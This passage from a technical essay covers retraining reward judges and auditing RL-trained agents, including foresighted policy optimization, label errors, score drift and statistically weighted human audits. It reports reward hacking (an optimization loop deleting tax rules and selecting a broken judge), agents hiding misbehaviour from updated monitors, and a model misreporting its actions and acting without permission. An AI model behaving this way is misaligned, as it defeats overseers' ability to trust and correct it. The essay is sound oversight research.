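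The proof also gives the point where the process settles. With the settings of the 50-dimensional simulation and typical starting weights, the formula gives a true value there of roughly 4 out of a possible 10, and the judge's score for the action is also about 4. A developer who tested this judge only on the policy's latest behaviour would find almost no error, even though much better behaviour exists.

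### Foresighted policy optimization

The remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the missing term to the reward. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large judges, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation:

correction(y) = −( r(y) − U(y) ) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

U(y) is the true value of y, and ‖∇r(y)‖² measures how strongly a training step on y would change the judge's score for y. The correction lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones, with a weight γ that the developer chooses.

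This version requires the true values, and a developer who had those for every rollout could simply use them as the reward. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a "lookahead" version, which replaces the correction with the change in score between the last two versions of the judge. If the old version gave a rollout 0.98, the new one gives it 0.60 and γ is 0.5, the reward is

0.60 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.98) = 0.41

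Lookahead relies on the assumption that a score that has just fallen was too high and probably still is. It can strengthen a correction that a refresh has begun, but it can't correct for harm that the refresh missed. For example, if both versions of the judge give the erased backups 0.98, the lookahead correction is zero.

The theory also assumes that the judge's training has a single best solution. In a small neural network, this assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints that Gauthier and colleagues examined. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as a more exact one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions).

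### How well it worked

In the controlled experiment, the policy chose ten numbers, and the true value peaked at 10 for one combination. The judge, a network with two layers of 32 units, received five new samples in each of 4,000 rounds and trained on the latest 50. With ordinary retraining, the policy first moved towards the best combination and then drifted away. With FPO, it ended close to the best combination. The experiment used the version of FPO that uses the true values, so it tests the theory more than it tests a practical method.

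In the other experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the original model supplied the preference labels for retraining the judge. Retraining updated only the judge's final layer, which limited the judge's capacity. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions based on common misconceptions.

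| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Lookahead is the only version a developer could normally use, and its advantage is slight. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each policy comes from a single training run, so neither p-value accounts for variation between runs.

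The results suggest that the correction helped, but without a comparison with the original model, they don't show whether ordinary retraining had made this policy worse. Part of the larger gain may also come from caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently change DNA, the policy trained with ordinary retraining correctly answered that none do, while the one trained with true preferences declined to give information. An agent that became more cautious in this way would complete fewer tasks.

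### Why other experiments found improvement

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization shrank over four rounds of retraining. Their set-up differed from the controlled experiment in several ways that could explain the opposite result.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, controlled experiment |
|---|---|---|
| New labels in each round | Correct, for pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions | Correct, for five samples close to the policy's current choice |
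| Judge | Pretrained language model, mostly with 70 million parameters | Network with two layers of 32 units |
| Old labels | Keeping all of them worked best | Only the latest 50 samples |
| Start of each round | The original policy worked best | Always the latest policy |
| Number of rounds | 4 | 4,000 |

Both experiments used correct labels, so wrong labels can't explain the difference, but the variety of the labelled samples might. Answers to 1,000 instructions cover a wide range of behaviour, while five nearly identical samples cover only one small region. By the time the judge has learned that region, the policy may have moved to another.

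Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect of the judge's capacity by enlarging both layers from 32 to 256 units. With the larger judge, ordinary retraining no longer collapsed in most respects and came much closer to the best outcome. But a judge doesn't have to be as complex as whatever defines the true outcome. The reward models of Wolf and colleagues had about a hundredth as many parameters as their gold model and still improved. It probably matters more that the judge can distinguish the behaviours the policy chooses between.

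How the policy was optimized may also explain some of the difference, since the controlled experiment always continued training from the latest policy, the choice that worked worst for Wolf and colleagues. Nobody has varied all these conditions in one experiment, so the explanation remains tentative, especially for agents.

This makes FPO something for a developer to try after keeping all the labels, using a more capable judge and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, which are simpler and better supported. The developer can also quickly check how the retrained judge classifies its own training examples. If it still gets many of them wrong, it is probably too simple or lacks the necessary evidence, and more labels of the same kind won't help much.

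### Labels that repeat old errors

Retraining can also fail because of errors in the new labels. If a stronger model labels the new rollouts, it may repeat the old judge's mistakes, as the tests of frontier models in the Jev study suggested. The software that handles the labels can also introduce errors.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that turned contract reviewers' feedback into labels. The program marked a clause acceptable whenever it didn't find a particular string, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the program labelled it compliant. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the judge relied on the label and counted the report as an error. The optimization loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to improve its score.

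The same could happen in a judge refresh if the old judge's verdict is the default label. Suppose people read 600 rollouts and can't decide about 60, and the software gives those 60 the old judge's verdicts. Many of the hardest cases would then enter the training data as safe, even though no person had decided they were.

A label may be wrong if it conflicts with other evidence, such as a reviewer's comment or a log that shows missing files. Rollouts that labelers can't decide on should stay out of the training data. It also helps to have a second person relabel a small sample without seeing the original labels or either judge's verdict.

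### Forgetting old exploits

A retrained judge can get worse at detecting an earlier exploit even as its overall accuracy rises. Suppose a test set has 300 rollouts, 20 of which show an old exploit. If the new judge classifies 14 more of the other 280 correctly but misses ten exploit rollouts that the old judge caught, it still classifies four more rollouts correctly overall.

The controlled experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that keeping more recent data isn't enough. Keeping the last 500 samples instead of only the latest one didn't reliably prevent collapse, but keeping every sample let the policy approach the best outcome. A limited store was enough for the Auditor of Beigi and colleagues, but it held difficult cases from earlier in training, which a window of recent samples would drop.

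The developer should report the retrained judge's miss rate for each past exploit separately and compare it with the previous judge's. If the rate for any exploit has clearly risen, the developer should give the stored examples of that exploit more weight and retrain the judge before resuming the agent's training. Waiting for the exploit to reappear in rollouts is risky because the agent may at first use it too rarely for it to appear in a sample.

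### Scores that change their meaning

The same confidence score can mean different things in two versions of a judge. Lee and colleagues chose their confidence threshold of 0.93 with version 1.13.0 of Jev. Applying the same rule to version 1.14.0 would have lowered the threshold to 0.86. A harmful response that Jev passed with 90% confidence would count as uncertain at a threshold of 0.93 but as missed harm at 0.86. Missed harm could therefore rise even if the policy did not change.

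Lee and colleagues kept the old threshold of 0.93 because the lower value depended on only one or two of the 100 calibration examples. At 0.93, the new version of the judge was 97.3% accurate on confident verdicts, above their required minimum of 95%. They trained Llama with judge version 1.13.0 and Qwen with version 1.14.0, so a difference between the two sets of runs could come from the policy, the judge or both.

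A change in the scale of the judge's scores also affects training. If the new judge's scores differ only half as much between safe and harmful rollouts, safety loses half its weight relative to a separate task reward, and the agent may take more risks even though the new judge ranks every rollout correctly. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't have this effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

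The developer should run the old and new versions of the judge on the same fixed set of rollouts and compare the average and spread of their scores, separately for safe and harmful rollouts. If the gap between the two groups has changed, the developer needs to change the weight of the judge's score in the reward. Earlier measurements of missed harm are comparable with new ones only if the developer recalculates them with the new version.

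### Overfitting to a small calibration set

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a drop in agreement from 80% on 15 code directories to 51.9% on the full 54. The drop on new directories was probably steeper. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge was right on 12 of them but on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting is the likely cause, but the labels on the full suite may also be less accurate, because senior engineers rated only 15 directories and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the rest. Chance may also have contributed. Even on 15 fresh cases that the judge wasn't tuned on, 12 correct would be compatible with a true rate as low as 52%, so a set that small can't show whether a judge is good enough.

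Attempts to improve this judge mostly failed. Four rounds of stricter definitions and added rules left agreement on the full suite between 42.6% and 46.3%, no higher than the 46.3% at the start. Agreement rose from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, but that was only three more directories than the original prompt got right.

In an earlier prototype, the judge's measured error improved even though the judge had stopped working. The loop that rewrote the judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began to return text that the software couldn't read. The software silently substituted a rating of 3 out of 5 for each unreadable answer. On average, 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken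 prompt. Counting unreadable answers as failures would have prevented this. A sudden drop in the variety of scores is another warning sign.

The usual protection against overfitting is a held-out test set that never influences the retraining. The report's optimization loop reveals only the overall score on that set, since details of the failures would let the next version adapt to them. In its largest suite, for contract editing, the agent's pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Most of the other suites had only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

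Even a good test set becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose between judge versions. It helps to add newly labelled rollouts at every refresh and to keep one set that the developer uses only for the final decision to resume training.

### When a new version keeps the old misses

A new version of the judge can pass all these checks and still have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues ran both versions of Jev on 4,324 labelled items, at a cost of $0.14 for the new version. In their main test, the new version confidently rated 29 harmful responses as harmless, compared with 30 for the old version. Neither version confidently flagged a harmless response. Anyone who had stopped training because of this weakness would have gained almost nothing by waiting for the update.

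The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items, depending on the dataset. The misses could still differ, since 1% of the main test's 1,609 responses is about 16. A developer would have to compare the missed cases individually to find out whether the 29 misses were among the original 30. This was also a vendor's update, not a retraining on the policy's outputs, so it is weak evidence of how well a targeted refresh works.

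Training against an updated monitor can also teach the agent to hide its misbehaviour better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots.

Lee and colleagues recommend different tests for updating a judge and replacing it. After an update, the developer repeats all the tests on labelled responses and changes the threshold only if it no longer meets the accuracy requirement. The developer also measures missed harm again in runs that train against the updated judge. After a replacement, the developer starts over with a new threshold and also repeats the human audit.

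It is safer to treat a judge retrained on the agent's own rollouts as a replacement, because the retraining was meant to change its verdicts on the behaviour that matters. With a commercial judge, the developer should use one version throughout each run and record that version with every score. If the vendor withdraws it during a run, training should pause until the new version has passed the same tests.

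## Human audits of the behaviour that survives

A retrained judge can catch every known exploit and still miss harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Reference judges and automatic checks may miss it too, so people have to read some of the rollouts to estimate how much remains.

### Which rollouts people should read

Auditors who read only what the judge flagged will find false alarms but no missed harm, so they have to spend most of their reading on rollouts that the judge passed. Part of the sample also has to be random, because auditors who read only the passed rollouts that another model flags will never see harm that both models miss.

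Auditors should not know the judge's verdict. An auditor who knows that a rollout passed may read it less carefully and defer to the judge in borderline cases. The auditors would then repeat some of the judge's mistakes and undercount its misses. The order of the rollouts can also reveal the verdict. If the first 60 all come from a group that a reference judge flagged, auditors will soon expect harm, so the groups should be shuffled together.

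Once the developer has retrained the judge on a set of labels, those labels are no longer held out. The judge will usually agree with them more often than with labels on new rollouts. For example, it might catch 95 of the 100 harmful rollouts it trained on but only 60 of 100 new ones.

If labels are too scarce to divide between training and measurement, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses every label for both. It trains several copies of a model, each without one portion of the labels, and checks each copy on the portion left out of its training. In the paper's experiments, this gave narrower confidence intervals than training on half the labels and measuring with the other half.

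### Running the audit

1. Run the checkpoint on held-out tasks with the sampling settings the agent will use once deployed. Take at most one rollout per task.
2. Score every rollout with the training judge and a reference judge, and use their verdicts to divide the rollouts into strata (groups to sample at different rates).
3. Write down the sample size for each stratum, the highest acceptable rate of missed harm and the action that will follow each possible result.
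4. Write a labelling guide with examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Allow three answers: harmful, harmless and cannot judge.
5. Have two people label every sampled rollout independently. A third person settles disagreements after reading both sets of reasons, but the original labels stay on record.
6. Multiply the harmful share of each stratum by that stratum's share of all rollouts, then add up the results.
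7. Apply the decision rule. Only then release the labels for retraining.

Auditors should separately count the rollouts that nobody can judge. If the developer also wants to know whether the harm the judge misses has changed during training, the sample should mix late rollouts with rollouts of the same tasks from an early checkpoint.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose people read 300 random passed rollouts and find no harm. If a share p of all passed rollouts is harmful, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the upper 95% bound, which the 3/n rule from the exposure calculation approximates:

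p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

So if the agent produced 100,000 rollouts that the judge passed, about 1,000 of them could still be harmful. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean rollouts, and even then 100 of the 100,000 could be harmful. If exactly 100 were harmful, a sample of 300 would contain at least one only 26% of the time.

Random samples small enough for people to review can therefore rule out common missed harm, but not rare and severe harm. For severe harm, it helps to define a stratum by the action instead of by a judge's verdict. A program can pick out every rollout that contains a payment or a permanent deletion, and people can read them all if there are only a few hundred.

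### Adding up the strata

Here is a made-up audit with 400 labelled rollouts:

| Stratum | Share of all rollouts | Labelled | Harmful | Harm as a share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 92% | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Training judge passes, reference judge flags | 3% | 60 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Training judge flags | 5% | 40 | 30 | 3.75% |

Twelve of 60 is 20%, and 20% of 3% is 0.6%, which is the estimate of missed harm. Pooling all 360 labels on passed rollouts without the weights would suggest that 3.3% of passed rollouts were harmful, when the correct figure is about 0.63%. The pooled figure is too high because the audit deliberately included far more suspicious rollouts than a random sample would.

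The 0.6% is also uncertain. Finding 12 harmful rollouts in 60 is compatible with a true share between about 11% and 32%, so harmful rollouts in this stratum could make up 0.3% to 1.0% of all rollouts. The clean stratum adds to the uncertainty because it is so large. To get an upper limit for the sum at 95% confidence, we can use a 97.5% limit for each stratum. The limit for the clean stratum is 1.2%, or 1.1% of all rollouts. Missed harm could then be as high as 2.1% of all rollouts, with over half of it in the clean stratum, where auditors found none.

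### Choosing the decision rule

Suppose a developer will accept a harmful rate of at most 1% among passed rollouts. The simplest rule is to read 300 and continue training only if none is harmful. An agent at the 1% limit would pass about 5% of the time, but a safer agent, with a true rate of 0.2%, would fail 45% of the time. If the developer instead reads 775 rollouts and allows up to three harmful ones, the agent at the limit still passes about 5% of the time, and the safer one passes about 93% of the time. The extra reading may be worth it to avoid repeatedly stopping good training runs.

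The developer has to fix the rule before seeing any labels, because reasons for another try are easy to find. If the developer could repeat a failed audit with 300 new rollouts, the agent at the 1% limit would have a 14% chance of passing at least one of three audits. A rule that allows a second batch should therefore set that batch's size in advance, count the harmful rollouts from both batches, and use a limit calculated for the whole procedure. The rule can also include a list of harms for which a single confirmed case stops training, whatever the estimated rate.

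### Correcting model labels with human labels

The strata, which are based on a reference judge's verdicts, determine what people read. Those verdicts can also be used in the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few trusted labels with many predictions from a model of unknown accuracy.

Let f be the model's label for a rollout and Y the human label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. People label n random rollouts, and the model labels those and N others. The estimated rate of harm is

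(average of f over the N rollouts) − (average of f − Y over the n rollouts)

The average of f − Y shows how much the model overstates harm where people have checked it, and subtracting it corrects the model's figure for the rest. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √( Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N )

When N is large, the margin depends mainly on how often the model and the person disagree. Survey statisticians already used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

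The basic method has two conditions. The labelled and unlabelled rollouts must be random samples from the same distribution, so labels from an earlier checkpoint won't do if the agent's behaviour has changed since. The model must also be independent of the labelled data, which rules out a judge retrained on those labels. Even when both conditions hold, the method corrects the model only towards what people would have said. If people make systematic errors, the estimate will contain them too. The formula for the margin is also only approximate, and a poor guide when the sample contains just a few harmful rollouts. (Angelopoulos and colleagues give other intervals that don't need this approximation.)

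*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies f by a weight λ in both averages. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

This example shows why the weight matters when harm is rare. Suppose 0.8% of 100,000 passed rollouts are harmful and people can label 1,000. An accurate reference judge flags 0.8% of the rollouts, and about 80% of those are harmful. An overcautious judge flags 3%, of which about 20% are harmful. The margins below are rough because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about eight harmful rollouts.

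| Method | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.55 |
| Accurate reference judge, λ = 1 | ±0.35 |
| Overcautious reference judge, λ = 1 | ±1.00 |
| Overcautious reference judge, λ = 0.2 | ±0.51 |
| Overcautious reference judge used to choose strata | ±0.35 |

With λ = 1, the overcautious judge makes the estimate less precise than if the developer had ignored it. With a better λ, the estimate is slightly more precise than without the judge. The judge is much more useful for choosing which rollouts people read. In the last row, about 210 of the 1,000 labels go to rollouts it flagged, compared with about 30 in a random sample. I would therefore start with stratified sampling unless the reference judge has already proved accurate on this agent's rollouts.

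### What people found in the Jev study

The reference judge in the Jev study was very overcautious. Lee and colleagues had two annotators independently label 200 chat responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs, which both used Jev's probability as the reward, with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. The annotators followed hazard guidelines from MLCommons, an organization that publishes AI benchmarks.

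| Stratum | Responses | Harmful by the final label | Harmful according to at least one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both pass | 98 | 0.1% after reweighting | Not reported |
| Jev confidently passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Jev is uncertain | 40 | 22.5% | 30.0% |

(Jev had confidently flagged the other two responses.)

In the second row, "flags" covers both of Qwen3Guard's warning labels, unsafe and controversial. Eight of the 60 responses had a final human label of harmful, or 13.3%, with an interval of 5.0% to 23.3%. Qwen3Guard had flagged all 60, which is 7.5 times as many. During training, Lee and colleagues had counted only "unsafe" as harmful. On that stricter definition, people confirmed two of 18, so the overstatement was ninefold. Lee and colleagues based their statement that reference judges overstated missed harm seven- to ninefold on these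 figures. The factor is rough, because two of 18 is compatible with a true share from about 1% to 35%.

The first row shows how much reweighting can matter. The counts imply that two of the 98 responses were harmful, and that both were among the 83 that gave a substantive answer. The other 15 were refusals. In the full pool, however, 94.5% of the responses were refusals, so the estimate is

0.945 × 0/15 + 0.055 × 2/83 ≈ 0.13%

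Without weights, the estimate would have been 2%. But the low figure relies on 15 refusals to represent nearly the whole pool, and although none of the 15 was worrying, the true rate among refusals could still be as high as 18%. Most refusals are presumably harmless, but many of the worrying responses in the WildGuard runs began with a refusal and then supplied what the user wanted, so labelling more refusals would have been worthwhile.

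The audit can't show whether missed harm rose or fell, because the annotators saw no responses from early in training. This matters because the earlier measurements were unclear for both runs. No one audited the runs with binary rewards, so all the evidence of escape in those runs comes from models.

### When the annotators disagree

The annotators agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. Kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

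κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One annotator could not judge seven of the 200 responses, which leaves 193 with two labels. The annotators disagreed on 29 of those, so they agreed on 85%. A kappa of 0.21 implies that they would have agreed on about 81% by chance:

(0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21

Chance agreement is this high because the raters labelled most responses "harmless". Two people who each marked a random 10% as harmful would agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Reporting only the 85% would make the labels look far more reliable than they were.

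When annotators disagreed, Lee and colleagues used one designated annotator's label. Among the 60 responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, 20 were labelled harmful by at least one annotator, but none by both. The designated annotator's labels gave the 13.3%. The other annotator's labels would have given at least 20%, and requiring both to label a response harmful would have given zero. The published interval of 5.0% to 23.3% covers only sampling error, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the annotators' disagreement.

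This also changes how to interpret the finding that frontier models caught only one of ten harmful responses that Jev had missed. None of the ten had a harmful label from both annotators. The models may have shared Jev's blind spot, or they may have taken the more lenient view in cases that people also find unclear. The evidence for a shared blind spot would be stronger if Jev and the models had missed responses that were clearly harmful.

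When harm is rare, even occasional labelling mistakes can make up most of the measured rate. If 0.5% of passed rollouts are harmful and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, and two thirds of that will be error. A second reading of every rollout marked harmful removes many of these mistakes with little extra work. Finding harm that the first reader missed requires a second reading of the rollouts marked harmless too, so step 5 gives every rollout two readers.

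When readers disagree about a rollout, it helps to find out why. If they disagree about what happened, they need more evidence. If they agree on the facts but not on whether the result counts as harm, adding readers will not settle it, and someone responsible for the agent has to decide where the boundary lies. The developer can then revise the guide and test it on rollouts that nobody has discussed. The decision rule should also state how many harmful labels are needed to pause training. One might be enough for a permanent deletion, while a complaint about tone might require harmful labels from both readers.

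High agreement between auditors would not prove that their labels were right either. Two people who read only the laptop agent's transcript might both wrongly call the change to the backup settings harmless.

### What auditors of an agent need to see

In a chat, the harmful content is usually in the response. An agent's harm is often in what changed outside the conversation, so auditors need at least:

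- the full sequence of tool calls and their results, including any the agent left out of its summary
- the relevant state before and after, such as which backup copies exist
- the user's request and every permission or limit that applied at the time.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's unreleased model GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. An auditor who read only the final message could miss false claims about the agent's actions, and would need to know what the user had allowed to tell whether the agent had gone too far.

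Auditors also need to see the whole rollout to recognize harm split across steps, such as the client list leaked in parts. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that observes the whole trajectory, not just single actions. For long rollouts, a program could list every state change with links to the calls that caused it, so auditors don't have to search thousands of lines.

The labelling guide can replace "Is this harmful?" with narrower questions about what changed, whether the user authorized it, whether it can be undone, and whether the agent reported it accurately. Two people are more likely to agree on these answers, and a disagreement on one shows what evidence is missing.

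It is harder to decide whether auditors should see the agent's own reasoning. It may show that the agent knew a deletion was forbidden, but it may also contain a persuasive excuse. Auditors could first label the actions and state changes without seeing the reasoning, then read it and record whether they would change the label. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on agent audits.

All this makes agent audits slow. If each rollout takes ten minutes to read, two people reading all 400 in the example would need about 133 hours in total. That is a reason to audit a few important checkpoints well, such as those before and after a judge refresh, and rely on quicker measurements in between.

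### What OpenAI keeps out of the reward and what it reviews

Some of these ideas appear in AI laboratories' stated practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI says it has not yet reached this goal.

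The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports guidelines under which automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, its written step-by-step reasoning. If the reward depended on that reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, and monitors would lose a source of evidence. A reference judge's score should stay out of the reward for the same reason. AgentSafeEvo's judge, however, reads the defender's reasoning and helps set the reward, so that reasoning would be poor independent evidence in an audit.

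Keeping a signal out of the reward also takes regular checks. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought in some training runs. The company found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. A similar check for a risk judge would trace every input to the reward and confirm that none are audit labels or reference scores.

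The guidelines also recommend reviewing training datasets both manually and automatically, and storing agent transcripts so that no one can alter them later. Dataset review can remove tasks that reward cheating, but rollouts still need to be audited because the same task may lead to new behaviour as the agent trains.

OpenAI's monitoring comes closer to the audit design above. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that small classifiers screen the activity first, and a random 5% of what they pass gets further review. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the classifiers detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. That is the right reason to sample, but the next reviewer is another model and may share the classifiers' errors. All activity from frontier training runs skips the classifiers and goes straight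 to this model, so a human audit of such a run would need a random sample of what the model passed.

Outside assessors could provide some of this human review. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo's work includes testing the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and it will have access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and behaviour that the monitors flagged. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

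OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days later, adds that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or deployment. Flagged behaviour can help assessors explain known failures. They would also need a random sample of unflagged rollouts to estimate how much harm the monitors miss.
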